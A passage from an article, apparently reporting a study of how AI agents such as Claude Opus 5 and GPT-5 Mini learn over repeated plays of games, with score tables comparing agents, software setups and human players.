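|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier plays | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
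| Claude Opus 5 with complete records of earlier plays | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

Opus 5 didn't improve without a memory of earlier plays, so the gains in the other rows come from experience. The software around the model matters about as much as the memory. Opus 5 gained more than twice as much in Claude Code as with complete records in its prompt, probably because it could check a theory before acting on it.

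Even so, agents often stopped learning too early. In the game about making gems, Opus 5 in OpenCode again ruled out too much after one failure, then repeated a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. In another game, where the player assigns an inn's guests to rooms, the agent had learned which guests must not stay next to each other. It still filled the rooms one at a time until no safe room remained for the last guest. On the next play, it kept some rooms free. The agent needed practice to make a good plan as well as to learn the rules.

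### Do people learn differently?

The best human peak, 84.3, combines the top performance in each game among 21 to 30 students, so it reflects luck as well as skill. The average student peaked lower than every agent in the study except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. Opus 5 in Claude Code came within three points of the best human peak and had a much higher average.

The study also compared how the top three people in each game and agents based on Opus 5 changed their play. Consecutive plays had a similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means exactly the same actions. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next play 33% of the time, against 22% for agents.

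People therefore seem to try more new things, but the recovery figures are weak evidence for this. They cover only 39 drops by people, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also chose these people for their high peak scores, which favours players who happened to set a personal best late.

Agents were better at games that reward patience and calculation. In one, the player sends inputs to a machine and must predict its outputs. Opus 5 wrote a program to work out the machine's rule and got full marks on its last two plays. One of the two best human players tested the machine 40 times on the first play, 17 times on each of the next two, once on the fourth and not at all on the fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that the effort may have put people off, but this player may just have felt confident.

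### Same rule, new menu

In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change with every play while the rules stay the same. This tests whether an agent has learned a rule or only memorised a solution. In one game, the player serves a king with hidden tastes from a menu that changes each time. GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, even though the king had accepted some first dishes and rejected others. Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected dishes and worked out a condition involving five features. It then used this condition to choose from new menus and repeatedly scored 100.

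Li and colleagues also ran a version of these games in which nothing changed between plays. The table shows how many points the agents' scores rose per play, on average, over ten plays.

| Agent | Same situation each time | New situation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier plays | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
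| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Every agent in the table that could remember earlier plays still improved when the situation changed, so some of what they learned carried over. Opus 5 kept most of its rate of improvement, while Sonnet 5 lost more than half. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 had learned to work out a boss's preferences from the objects on their desk, but Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch.

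The rates are a rough measure, because an agent that does well from the start has less room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher in Codex than in OpenCode across all 20 games, which may be why it improved more slowly in Codex when the situation stayed the same.

A new menu with the same king is also a fairly small change, closer to a new save file in ASKA than to a new game. The agents chose from a list of valid actions, so when an attempt failed, they never had to work out whether their theory was wrong or they had carried out the action badly, as an agent in a 3D world must.
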